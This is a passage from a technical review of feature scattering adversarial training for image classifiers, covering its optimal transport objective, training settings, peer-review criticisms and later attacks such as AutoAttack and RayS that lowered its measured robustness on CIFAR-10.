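| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the third row, each image has moved exactly onto its neighbour's clean features. Under a fixed matching, this is a large change, but the optimal transport distance is zero because the two batches occupy the same points. In the last row, each image has turned through the same angle but away from its neighbour, and the distance is 1. So the distance doesn't increase when two neighbours swap features, but it does when samples move away from the clean batch as a whole.

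The fourth row shows a limit to this. Image 1 has moved onto image 2, which has stayed where it was. No perturbed point is now near image 1's clean features, but the marginals still require the plan to match them, so the distance is 0.5, the same as with the fixed matching. The objective ignores movement only when images exchange places, either in a pair or around a longer chain.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

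For two batches of n equally weighted images, at least one optimal transport plan is a one-to-one matching. Standard solvers can find it, but their running time grows at least as fast as n³ log n. Zhang and Wang describe exact minimisation as intractable in general, which seems too strong for their own batches of 60. Speed still matters, because training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs in batches of 60 means solving about 167,000 such problems.

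Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem easier by rewarding plans that spread their weight. The solver minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) − η H(T), where H(T) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ

H is the entropy of the plan, which is low when a few pairs carry all the weight and highest when all pairs carry the same. The regularisation parameter η sets how much entropy counts against cost, and Zhang and Wang use 0.01. (Cuturi writes 1/λ for η, so this is λ = 100.) The problem now has exactly one solution, and it has a simple form:

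Tᵢⱼ = pᵢ · exp(−c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)/η) · qⱼ

The only unknowns are the positive factors pᵢ, one per row, and qⱼ, one per column. The solver finds them by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns until both have the required sums, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains. Each round takes about n² operations of a kind that a graphics processor does quickly.

Suppose a batch of two has four possible pairs, three with equal costs and one with a cost about 0.014 lower. Dividing by 0.01 and taking exponentials gives the lower-cost pair a value about four times the others, so the table starts in the proportions (4, 1) and (1, 1). Rescaling each row to add up to ½ gives (0.40, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.25). The columns now add up to 0.65 and 0.35. Rescaling them to ½ gives (0.31, 0.14) and (0.19, 0.36), but the rows no longer add up to exactly ½. Repeating these two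 steps converges to (⅓, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅓). An exact solver would put all the weight on the diagonal, whereas the regularised plan puts a third of it on the matching with the slightly higher cost.

With η = 0.01, this blending matters only when costs differ by a few hundredths. In the earlier batch of two, where the costs were 0.2 and 0.4, the plan gives the lower-cost pairs about 500 million times the weight of the others. If η were 0.2, the lower-cost pairs would get only 73% of the weight, and the distance would be 0.254 instead of 0.2. Cuturi found that on handwritten digits the regularised distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even with weak regularisation.

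In a random CIFAR-10 batch of 60, each image has on average about six others of its own class. A well-trained network gives images of the same class similar logits, so the costs of matching them to one another are probably similar too. The plan can then spread an image's weight over several images of its own class and give almost none to images of other classes.

### One training step

Zhang and Wang repeat the following steps for every batch.

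1. Copy the current network and compute the logits of the clean images on the copy.
2. Shift every input value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the logits of the shifted images, find the transport plan with the Sinkhorn solver, and compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the shifted images.
4. Move each input value by one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, then project it back into the cube and the valid pixel range.
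5. Classify the resulting images with the original network, compute the cross-entropy loss with their smoothed true labels, and update the weights.

The random shift in step 2 is essential. If the attack started from the clean images, the two batches would be identical and the distance would be 0, its minimum. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so step 4, which uses the gradient's sign, would leave the images unchanged. Since the attack takes only one step, the network would then train on clean data. (With the entropy term, a small gradient can remain, but it comes only from the weight that the plan gives to other images.) PGD doesn't have this problem because the classification loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. In the published code, *attack_methods.py*, the random start is optional for PGD, but the feature scattering attack always uses it.

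If the step is as long as the budget, 8, an input value that starts 5 below its clean value and moves up ends 3 above it. One that starts 5 above and moves up would end 13 above, so the projection brings it back to 8 above.

The gradient in step 3 treats the plan as constant, although the plan also depends on the perturbed images. A reviewer inferred this from the algorithm's description, and Zhang and Wang confirmed it. For the exact distance, this shortcut gives the right gradient wherever the optimal plan is unique, because that plan stays optimal after a small enough change in the transport costs. With the entropy term, the shortcut gives an approximate gradient.

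The attack also computes the plan only once, at the random starting points. If the single step moves two images past each other, the algorithm doesn't detect the exchange. The objective therefore has the property shown in the batch of two, but a one-step attack has it only to the extent that the gradient at the starting points reflects it. An attack with more steps would recompute the plan at each step.

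### Settings

For the main experiments, Zhang and Wang trained WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs with ε = 8, one attack step, batches of 60 and a starting learning rate of 0.1, which they changed after 60 and 90 epochs. They also cropped and flipped the images at random, as is standard.

Their PGD baseline took seven attack steps per batch and trained for 100 epochs, because they saw its performance stabilise before then. For each image, it computes seven gradients per epoch for the attack and one for the weight update, or 800 over all of training. Feature scattering computes one gradient for the attack and one for the weight update, and also needs the logits of the clean image. Over its 200 epochs, that makes 400 gradients per image, so it needs roughly half the computation. A reviewer had worried that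 feature scattering used more computation than the baseline because it solves a transport problem, which would be true if both took the same number of attack steps.

The label smoothing is unusually strong. With a setting of 0.5, the training target gives the true class only about half of the probability, and the nine other classes share the rest. Zhang and Wang argue that an attack which spreads out the features should be paired with labels that are also spread out. They compare this to mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images along with their labels. They say they chose 0.5 without tuning and that the method needs label smoothing to work well. Smoothing can also affect how well attacks work on the finished network, which complicates comparison with networks trained on ordinary labels.

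### Two objectives instead of one

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the attack and the training use the same loss. Feature scattering uses two different quantities:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where x′₁, …, x′ₙ maximise D

This is a bilevel problem: one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. Both depend on the weights θ, since D uses the network's features. But a perturbation that makes D large does not necessarily make the loss large.

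Suppose a network with three classes gives a clean image the logits (5, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. One perturbation changes them to (5, −3, −3), and another to (3, 3.2, 0). For simplicity, the batch contains only this image, so the distance equals the cost.

| Logits | Cosine cost | Classification loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0), clean | 0 | 0.02 | correct |
| (5, −3, −3) | 0.34 | 0.0007 | correct |
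| (3, 3.2, 0) | 0.19 | 0.82 | wrong |

Feature scattering would choose (5, −3, −3), which moves the features further but makes the network more confident in the right answer, whereas PGD would choose (3, 3.2, 0), which the network misclassifies. Halving all three logits to (2.5, 0.5, 0) would also raise the loss, to 0.20, without changing the cosine cost. How often the two objectives favor different perturbations in practice depends on the network. They probably often agree, because turning the logits away from their clean direction usually lowers the highest one.

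One consequence of this difference is that a low training loss on scattered images is weak evidence of a low worst-case loss. Each x′ᵢ is only one of the permitted images, so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss in the cube and may be far below it. PGD also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it searches for that loss directly.

When the weights θ change, the loss on x′ᵢ changes directly, and it also changes because the attack would now produce a different x′ᵢ. The weight update ignores the second effect. Danskin's theorem justifies this only if the perturbations maximise the same loss that training lowers, but feature scattering maximises D instead. The update is therefore an approximation, though a sensible one.

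### How a batch becomes coupled

Training on perturbed images is roughly equivalent to training on clean ones with an extra penalty. Write δᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ for the perturbation of image i. If δᵢ is small, then

L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ≈ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)·δᵢ

Averaging over the batch gives the ordinary training loss plus

R = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)·δᵢ

R is a regulariser, a term that makes training favour some networks over others. For FGSM, δᵢ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)), so each product becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. R then penalises steep losses. It is never negative, and each image's term doesn't depend on the other images.

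For feature scattering, δᵢ comes from the gradient of D. Let aⱼ be the features of clean image j and bᵢ those of the perturbed image i, both rescaled to length 1. With the plan held constant, the part of D that involves x′ᵢ is

Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ (1 − aⱼ·bᵢ) = (1 − mᵢ·bᵢ)/n, where mᵢ = n Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ aⱼ

The vector mᵢ is an average of the clean features, weighted by how much each clean image contributes to perturbed image i. Raising D means turning bᵢ away from mᵢ. Carrying this back through the network gives the gradient for the image:

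gᵢ = −Jᵢᵀ (mᵢ − (mᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ) / (n ‖f(x′ᵢ)‖)

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, and the bracket is the part of mᵢ perpendicular to bᵢ. If rᵢ is the random start, α the step size and Π the projection into the permitted range, then δᵢ = Π(rᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ)). Substituting this into R gives the coupled regulariser:

R ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ) · Π(rᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ))

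The images are coupled through mᵢ, which contains the features of every clean image to which the plan gives weight. The plan depends on all the perturbed images, because it divides the same clean images among them. Changing one image can therefore change the perturbation of another.

In the batch of two, the clean features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and perturbed image 1 is at (0.6, 0.8). If perturbed image 2 is at (0.8, 0.6), the optimal plan matches perturbed image 1 to the clean features (0, 1), and the attack turns it away from them, towards (1, 0). If perturbed image 2 is at (0, 1) instead, the optimal plan matches each image to its own perturbed version. The attack then turns perturbed image 1 in the opposite direction, away from (1, 0), even though only perturbed image 2 has changed.

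Unlike the FGSM penalty, this R can be negative, since gᵢ need not point in a direction that raises the loss. The approximation is also rough because a deep network's loss surface is far from linear at ε = 8, so the first-order term shows where the coupling enters but doesn't measure its strength.

The submitted version of the paper presented the coupling as a theorem, which the reviewers agreed was meaningless. According to the programme committee's summary on Zhang and Wang's paper, the theorem never defined "coupled", and subtracting the average clean loss from any training objective always leaves a penalty. Any penalty can also be made coupled by adding a tiny coupled term with no practical effect. The committee advised replacing the theorem with an explanation of how the coupling arises. The derivation above gives such an explanation, but it doesn't prove that coupling makes a network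 more robust.

Another reviewer pointed out that Zhang and Wang combine two separate ideas: a label-free attack on features and a coupling of the perturbations across images. Fixed one-to-one matching keeps the attack but removes the coupling, since mᵢ is then aᵢ. When Zhang and Wang tested this variant, it had lower accuracy under their attacks than optimal transport, which suggests that the coupling helps.

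### A substitute objective on the same network

Papers sometimes call D a surrogate objective because it stands in for the classification loss. "Surrogate" can also mean a proxy model, which feature scattering does not use. The copy in step 1 has the same weights as the network in training, and each batch gets a new copy. In *attack_methods.py* the copy runs in evaluation mode, which keeps the attack from disturbing the network's running statistics. The code also has a black-box option that requires a second network, but even then it computes the perturbations on a copy of the network in training.

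Leaving out the labels also doesn't remove all information about the class. The clean logits contain the network's own prediction, which for most training images will eventually be correct. If the plan matches an image mainly to itself and other images of its class, turning its logits away from mᵢ tends to lower the score of that predicted class. This resembles the remedy of Kurakin and colleagues, which was to attack the predicted label instead of the true one. The method's design doesn't rule out that a network could learn to recognise such perturbations, since the attack takes only one step and one-step perturbations were the ones that leaked labels in their experiments. But the random start and the influence of the other images make the perturbation harder to predict.

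Without a fixed proxy, the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues also remains possible. The network could learn to distort its features near the clean images so that the scattering step produces harmless images. Only attacks on the trained network can show whether this has happened.

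## 2019: the robustness reported for feature scattering

In 2019, Zhang and Wang attacked their trained networks with PGD on two different losses. They reported much higher robust accuracy than their PGD-trained baseline, and higher clean accuracy. Croce and Hein later reported that AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 36.64%, so the white-box figures below are only upper bounds.

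### White-box accuracy

PGD-20 means twenty steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual classification loss. CW-20 takes the same kind of steps but raises a margin loss named after Carlini and Wagner:

CW(x, y) = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) − z_y

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. The value is negative while the true class has the highest logit and becomes positive once another class has a higher one. Cross-entropy depends on all the logits, so an attack can increase it by slightly raising the logits of several wrong classes without any of them exceeding the true class's logit.

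The table compares feature scattering with the PGD baseline on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes).

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| SVHN, PGD | 93.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
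| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 59.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 73.9% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 34.6% | 30.6% |

Feature scattering has the higher accuracy in every column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the attack. Between PGD-20 and CW-100, the lead falls from 25.6 points to 15.2 on CIFAR-10, from 24.6 to 7.6 on CIFAR-100, and from 15.0 to 3.5 on SVHN. Nearly all of the change comes from feature scattering's own accuracy, which varies by 10 to 17 points across the four attacks, depending on the dataset. The baseline's accuracy varies by less than three points on any dataset.

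The PGD baseline was also weaker than TRADES, then the best published method on CIFAR-10. One reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper put feature scattering's gain over TRADES at 4 points, presumably by comparing its 60.6% under CW-100 with the 56.6% known for TRADES.

### Signs that the attacks were too weak

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 8 points lower under CW-20 than under PGD-20. The two attacks have the same budget and number of steps, so PGD-20 missed an existing adversarial example for at least 8% of the test images. At 100 steps the gap is still 8 points, and on CIFAR-100 it is almost 16. A reviewer called the CIFAR-10 gap suspicious because the two losses lead to similar accuracies by 100 steps on typical robust models.

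Some gap between accuracy under cross-entropy and CW attacks is normal. When Croce and Hein later ran PGD with momentum on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the CW loss, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap for feature scattering is nearly twice as large, and the PGD baseline is no less accurate with the CW loss than with cross-entropy.

On SVHN, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so 20 steps were far too few, and nothing in the table shows that 100 were enough. Athalye and colleagues had used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their attacks, depending on how long each took to converge. Another reviewer made the same complaint about the whole paper, that accuracy kept falling as the number of steps grew and Zhang and Wang had stopped at 100.

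Zhang and Wang replied with longer attacks on CIFAR-10. After 500 and 1,000 steps of PGD, the network's accuracy was 66.8% and 66.4%, and with the CW loss it was 59.0% and 58.8%. They said that the gap between the two losses was smaller under these stronger attacks, though at 1,000 steps it was still 7.6 points. They attributed the remaining gap to the method's training, which uses a one-step attack without labels. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why PGD on cross-entropy misses adversarial examples that the CW loss finds.

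They also plotted the loss over 100 steps from several random starts. It rose steadily and levelled off at about the same height each time, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. A plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because on the robust CIFAR-10 and MNIST models that Croce and Hein examined, PGD with momentum, whatever its step size, levelled off at a lower loss than a better search reached. They attribute this partly to the fixed step size, and warn that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

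Zhang and Wang ran each long attack five times from random starts and reported the run with the lowest accuracy. A reviewer pointed out that the proper method is to count an image as robust only if none of the five runs fools the network on it. Suppose there are ten images, and one run fools the network on images 1, 2 and 3 while another fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. Each run gives 70% accuracy, so the reported figure would be 70%. But five of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so the right figure is 50%. The accuracies of Zhang and Wang's five runs differed by at most 0.3 points, but the runs may still have fooled the network on different images.

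### Transfer attacks from two proxies

In the submitted version of the paper, transfer attacks made on an undefended network appeared to lower CIFAR-10 accuracy to 59.7%, slightly below the 60.6% under the white-box CW-100 attack. All three reviewers noticed this possible sign of gradient masking.

Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered white-box results in the transfer table by mistake, and gave new figures. In the first row, the proxy is an undefended network, and in the second it is another network trained with feature scattering.

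| Proxy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| Feature scattering | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 79.8% |

Transfer attacks are now weaker than white-box attacks, as expected. On the project page for *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) conclude from the two sets of results together that the robustness comes from a better model "instead of gradient masking".

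Testing with images made on an undefended proxy rules out the crudest kind of masking. Such images cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network to little more than half, while the feature-scattering network lost about one point. But they barely affected the PGD-trained network either, so the test can't measure how robust a network really is.

The second proxy is closer to the target, and its examples are stronger, but by less than one might expect. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, examples from a copy trained in the same way did about 60% of the damage of a white-box attack. Here the figure under PGD-20 is about 43%, a loss of 8.4 points compared with 19.5 for the white-box attack. Perhaps two feature-scattering networks have less in common than two of the networks in those experiments. Or perhaps PGD is bad at finding adversarial examples on the proxy for the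 same reason that it is bad at finding them on the target. If the training method distorts the gradients, it distorts them in both networks, so attacking one with examples made on the other will not reveal the distortion.

A proxy with sound gradients and some robustness of its own, such as a PGD-trained network, would have been more informative. Even then, passing the transfer test would not have shown that the model was robust, because 80% accuracy on transferred examples can't raise the upper bound of 60.6% that white-box CW-100 had already set.

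The reviewers had also asked for an attack that needs no gradients. Zhang and Wang ran a greedy local search, which changes pixels by trial and error, and reported 89.9% accuracy. One reviewer replied that this attack seemed weak, and the results support this. CW-100 had already fooled the network on about 29% of the test images, not counting those it misclassified without an attack. The local search fooled it on almost none of these, so the search's failure on the remaining images is very little evidence that the network is robust on them.

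Once the transfer error had been explained, one reviewer raised their score from 5 to 7 but remained uneasy that nobody had caught it before submission. This reviewer gave weight to the promise of open code, which would let others check the claims. The programme committee accepted Zhang and Wang's paper and encouraged them to correct the transfer results and the scoring of restarts, add more gradient-free attacks, and release the code and trained models.

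### Which part of the method raised the figures

Zhang and Wang also replaced parts of the method one at a time. In the first three rows of the table below, they changed the perturbation used in training. In the last two, they kept the feature attack but changed the matching between clean and perturbed images. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

| Training perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
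| Random | 29.9% |
| Label-guided attack | 56.0% |
| Feature scattering, optimal transport | 70.5% |
| Feature scattering, uniform matching | 57.1% |
| Feature scattering, one-to-one matching | 57.5% |

The label-guided run is a fairer comparison for feature scattering than the PGD baseline, because it differs from feature scattering only in the attack and uses the same strong label smoothing. It beats the baseline by 11 points. So scattering itself accounts for at most 14.5 points of feature scattering's 25.6-point lead over the baseline, and the rest comes from how Zhang and Wang trained the network.

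The random run also suggests that the shared settings raise the PGD-20 figure, even when the training perturbations are nearly harmless. A network trained only on random noise should do little better under PGD-20 than Zhang and Wang's undefended network, which scored 0.0%, but this one scored 29.9%.

The two simpler matchings score almost the same as the label-guided attack. Dropping the labels and attacking features instead therefore adds one or two points, and choosing the optimal transport plan adds another 13. Zhang and Wang present this as support for using the relations between images. But uniform matching also couples the images, because it pushes every perturbed image away from the average clean features of the whole batch, and it scores slightly below the one-to-one matching, which has no coupling. If the coupling helps, it must matter which images the plan joins.

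It is unclear why the plan matters so much. In a well-trained network, it should differ from one-to-one matching mainly by mixing images of the same class, and thirteen points is a large difference for that mixing to produce. One reviewer wanted this comparison taken further, but Zhang and Wang left that to later work.

Zhang and Wang tested the batch size, which limits how many neighbours an image can have. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 58.7% with batches of 40, 62.7% with batches of 50, and between 68.2% and 68.4% with batches of 60, 70 and 80. They explain that larger batches make the matching easier. This fits the rise in accuracy, but not why it stopped suddenly at 60, the size they had chosen for the paper.

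The network that Zhang and Wang trained on attacks towards random classes reached 49.9% accuracy under PGD-100 and 48.5% under CW-100, a gap of only 1.4 points between the two losses. Making attacks without the true label is evidently not enough to produce feature scattering's figures.

### The dependence on label smoothing

A reviewer said they had never seen smoothing as strong as 0.5 in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and asked for results at lower settings, with the same smoothing applied to the PGD baseline. Zhang and Wang supplied these results without naming the attack, but the figures match those for PGD-100.

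| Smoothing | PGD baseline | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.1 | 46.4% | 56.2% |
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| 0.3 | 46.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.4 | 46.2% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.6 | 45.6% | 70.1% |
| 0.7 | 46.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.8 | 47.4% | 69.7% |

Without smoothing, feature scattering does worse than the baseline by almost 10 points. Smoothing of 0.1 adds 21 points and 0.5 adds 33, while the baseline never gains more than 2.6. The setting used in the paper was not the best one. Robustness drops at 0.4 and then jumps 9.5 points at 0.5, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. That would make the smaller differences between variants hard to trust.

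Zhang and Wang say the weak result without label smoothing is expected, because the method takes only one attack step and they consider smoothed labels a necessary part of it. The table is equally consistent with a less favourable explanation, that smoothing made the trained network harder for PGD to attack without removing the adversarial examples.

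## 2020 and 2021: stronger attacks lower the measured robustness

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Wang had released. The network's robust accuracy fell to 36.64%, from the 60.6% published in 2019. Its clean accuracy was 89.98%, as in the original results, so a faulty copy of the network can't explain the drop. Two other attacks, one using only the network's predicted labels and the other using its hidden layers, also lowered robust accuracy well below 60.6%.

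### An attack that sets its own step size

PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the best size differs from one network to another. Large steps explore the cube quickly but overshoot good points, while small steps improve a good point but may never leave a poor region. AutoAttack uses Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

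Suppose ε is 8 and the attack has 100 steps. The first step size is 2ε, or 16, the full width of the cube. After 22 steps, if fewer than three quarters of them (16 or fewer) raised the loss, APGD halves the step size to 8 and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It checks again after steps 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the checks become more frequent as the search narrows. It also halves the step size if the previous check left it unchanged and the highest loss has not risen since. This second rule stops the attack from cycling, where most steps raise the loss but none reaches a new high.

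APGD also uses momentum. Each move is three quarters of the new step plus one quarter of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

On the 43 networks that Croce and Hein also attacked with fixed-step PGD, switching to APGD while keeping the cross-entropy loss lowered the average accuracy only from 54.8% to 54.0%. Replacing cross-entropy with the loss described next had a larger effect, lowering the average accuracy under APGD to 48.5%.

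### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits can mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as they did in neural level sets, a 2019 defence. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the defence's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

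DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c doesn't change the DLR loss, because c multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because both parts are differences between logits. For example, if the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5, but the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.14 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and its gradient becomes too small for ordinary computer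 arithmetic to represent. Since rescaling leaves the DLR loss the same at every image, its gradient with respect to the image also stays the same.

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest in its place, the numerator and denominator would be equal for every correctly classified image. The loss would then always be −1, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

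A targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

DLRₜ(x, y) = − (z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Using the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents the loss from being constant when t is the class with the third-highest logit. An untargeted attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if the boundary with another class is closer. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack tries all nine wrong classes, including vulnerable ones that start with low scores.

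### The four parts and what each found

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and uses that approximation to find a nearby point on the other side.
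4. Square Attack, the query-only method, which changes square patches of the image at random and uses the network's scores to decide which changes to keep.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Zhang and Wang's reviewer had asked for this scoring rule, and here it applies to different attacks as well as to repeated runs.

The table gives the results for feature scattering and for a PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, both at ε = 8.

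| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 36.64% | 44.04% |

The feature-scattering network is almost 20 points more accurate than the PGD-trained network under APGD with cross-entropy, but 7 points less accurate when the same search uses the targeted DLR loss. Across the three white-box attacks, the feature-scattering network's accuracy varies by 27 points, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy hardly changes.

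The adaptive step size alone accounts for little of the drop. Zhang and Wang had measured 66.4% accuracy after 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, two points above APGD's result after 100 steps. An untargeted DLR attack with five restarts, which is not part of AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 48.96%, and targeting each wrong class separately lowered it by almost 12 more points. For the PGD-trained network, the same change from untargeted to targeted attacks lowered accuracy by less than two points. One proposed cause of such differences is imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and may keep the attack from following a useful direction.

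FAB doesn't use the DLR loss, yet it lowered accuracy to 38.48%, close to the DLR result. This suggests that the DLR result isn't due to some peculiarity of that loss. The two attacks also fooled the network on mostly the same images. Combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points more than the strongest single attack did, or 65 of the 10,000 test images.

Square Attack is weaker than both but stronger than APGD with cross-entropy, although it doesn't use gradients. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, five show the same reversal. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of all five by more than 11 points, but lowered that of only four of the other 20 by more than 10 points. In this group, the reversal reliably indicated that the published robustness was inflated, but some networks without it also had inflated figures.

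AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the 25 networks. Feature scattering would have been fourth by the published figures but is 16th under AutoAttack, while the PGD-trained network is tenth. Adversarial interpolation training, a related method that alters both the images and their labels, fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and is just below feature scattering.

No single attack in AutoAttack works on every defence. On a 2020 defence with a discontinuous classifier, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. On every deterministic network, its result was within 12 points of the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

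### RayS: an attack that sees only the predicted label

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses even less information than Square Attack. For each image it submits, it receives only the predicted class, without scores or gradients. A small change to the image usually doesn't change the prediction, so most queries don't indicate whether the attack is getting closer.

RayS avoids this by measuring distances to the decision boundary. It picks a direction in which every input value moves up or down by the same amount, and finds how far the image can move before the prediction changes. This distance is the direction's radius. If the radius is at most ε, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, RayS reverses the movement of some values to look for a direction with a smaller radius. Limiting the search to such directions is sensible because earlier work had found that PGD mostly ends at corners of the cube.

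A CIFAR-10 image still has 2³⁰⁷² such directions, so the order of the search matters. RayS first reverses all the signs together, then those in each half of the image, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. It tests each new direction at the smallest radius found so far. If the prediction doesn't change there, the new direction can't be better, and RayS rejects it after one query. Otherwise, a binary search finds the new radius.

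Suppose an image has four input values, the budget is 8, and the prediction changes when this score reaches zero:

score = 42 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₃ + δ₄

The attack has no access to this formula. It first lowers all four values together. The score falls by 3 for each unit of distance, so the radius is 14, well outside the budget. Reversing the first half of the signs makes the score rise, so the quick check rejects that direction. Reversing the second half gives (−, −, +, +), which lowers the score by 5 per unit, for a radius of 8.4. RayS then reverses one sign at a time. Reversing the first, second or third fails the quick check, but reversing the fourth gives (−, −, +, −). The score now falls by 7 per unit, so the radius is 6 and the attack succeeds.

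With enough queries, RayS reaches a direction that no single reversal can improve. A direction that differs by many reversals might still have a smaller radius, so the accuracy measured under RayS is again only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

Chen and Gu tested RayS on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 0.031, with up to 40,000 queries per image. They compared it with white-box attacks and with two attacks that use the network's scores: Square Attack, which uses the CW loss here, and SignHunter, which estimates the sign of the cross-entropy gradient from queries.

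| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| PGD-100 | 70.4% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| CW-100 | 54.8% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| SignHunter | 67.3% | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| Square Attack | 55.3% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| RayS | 44.5% | 54.0% | 57.3% |

RayS is slightly weaker than PGD on the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, as one would expect from an attack that uses so little information. On the feature-scattering network it is 26 points stronger, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the sampled images. Since PGD uses gradients and RayS does not, this is evidence that following the cross-entropy gradient leads away from many adversarial examples. With 1,000 images, sampling error is around three points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

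Despite this result, the network's gradients can still guide an attack. AutoAttack's gradient-based parts, with a better loss and more attempts, reached a lower accuracy than RayS. SignHunter uses only queries, so numerical problems in the gradient computation shouldn't affect it, yet it did almost as badly as PGD. Square Attack, which uses the CW loss, did 12 points better. The main difficulty therefore seems to be the loss that the attack tries to raise.

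Chen and Gu also averaged the smallest radius RayS found for each test image. The averages were 0.030 for feature scattering, 0.038 for PGD training and 0.040 for TRADES, or about 7.7, 9.7 and 10.2 on the 0 to 255 scale. These averages don't depend on the choice of ε, so testing at ε = 8 doesn't explain feature scattering's weak result. They may all be too high, though, because RayS can miss the nearest part of the boundary.

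### LAFEAT: adding losses from hidden layers

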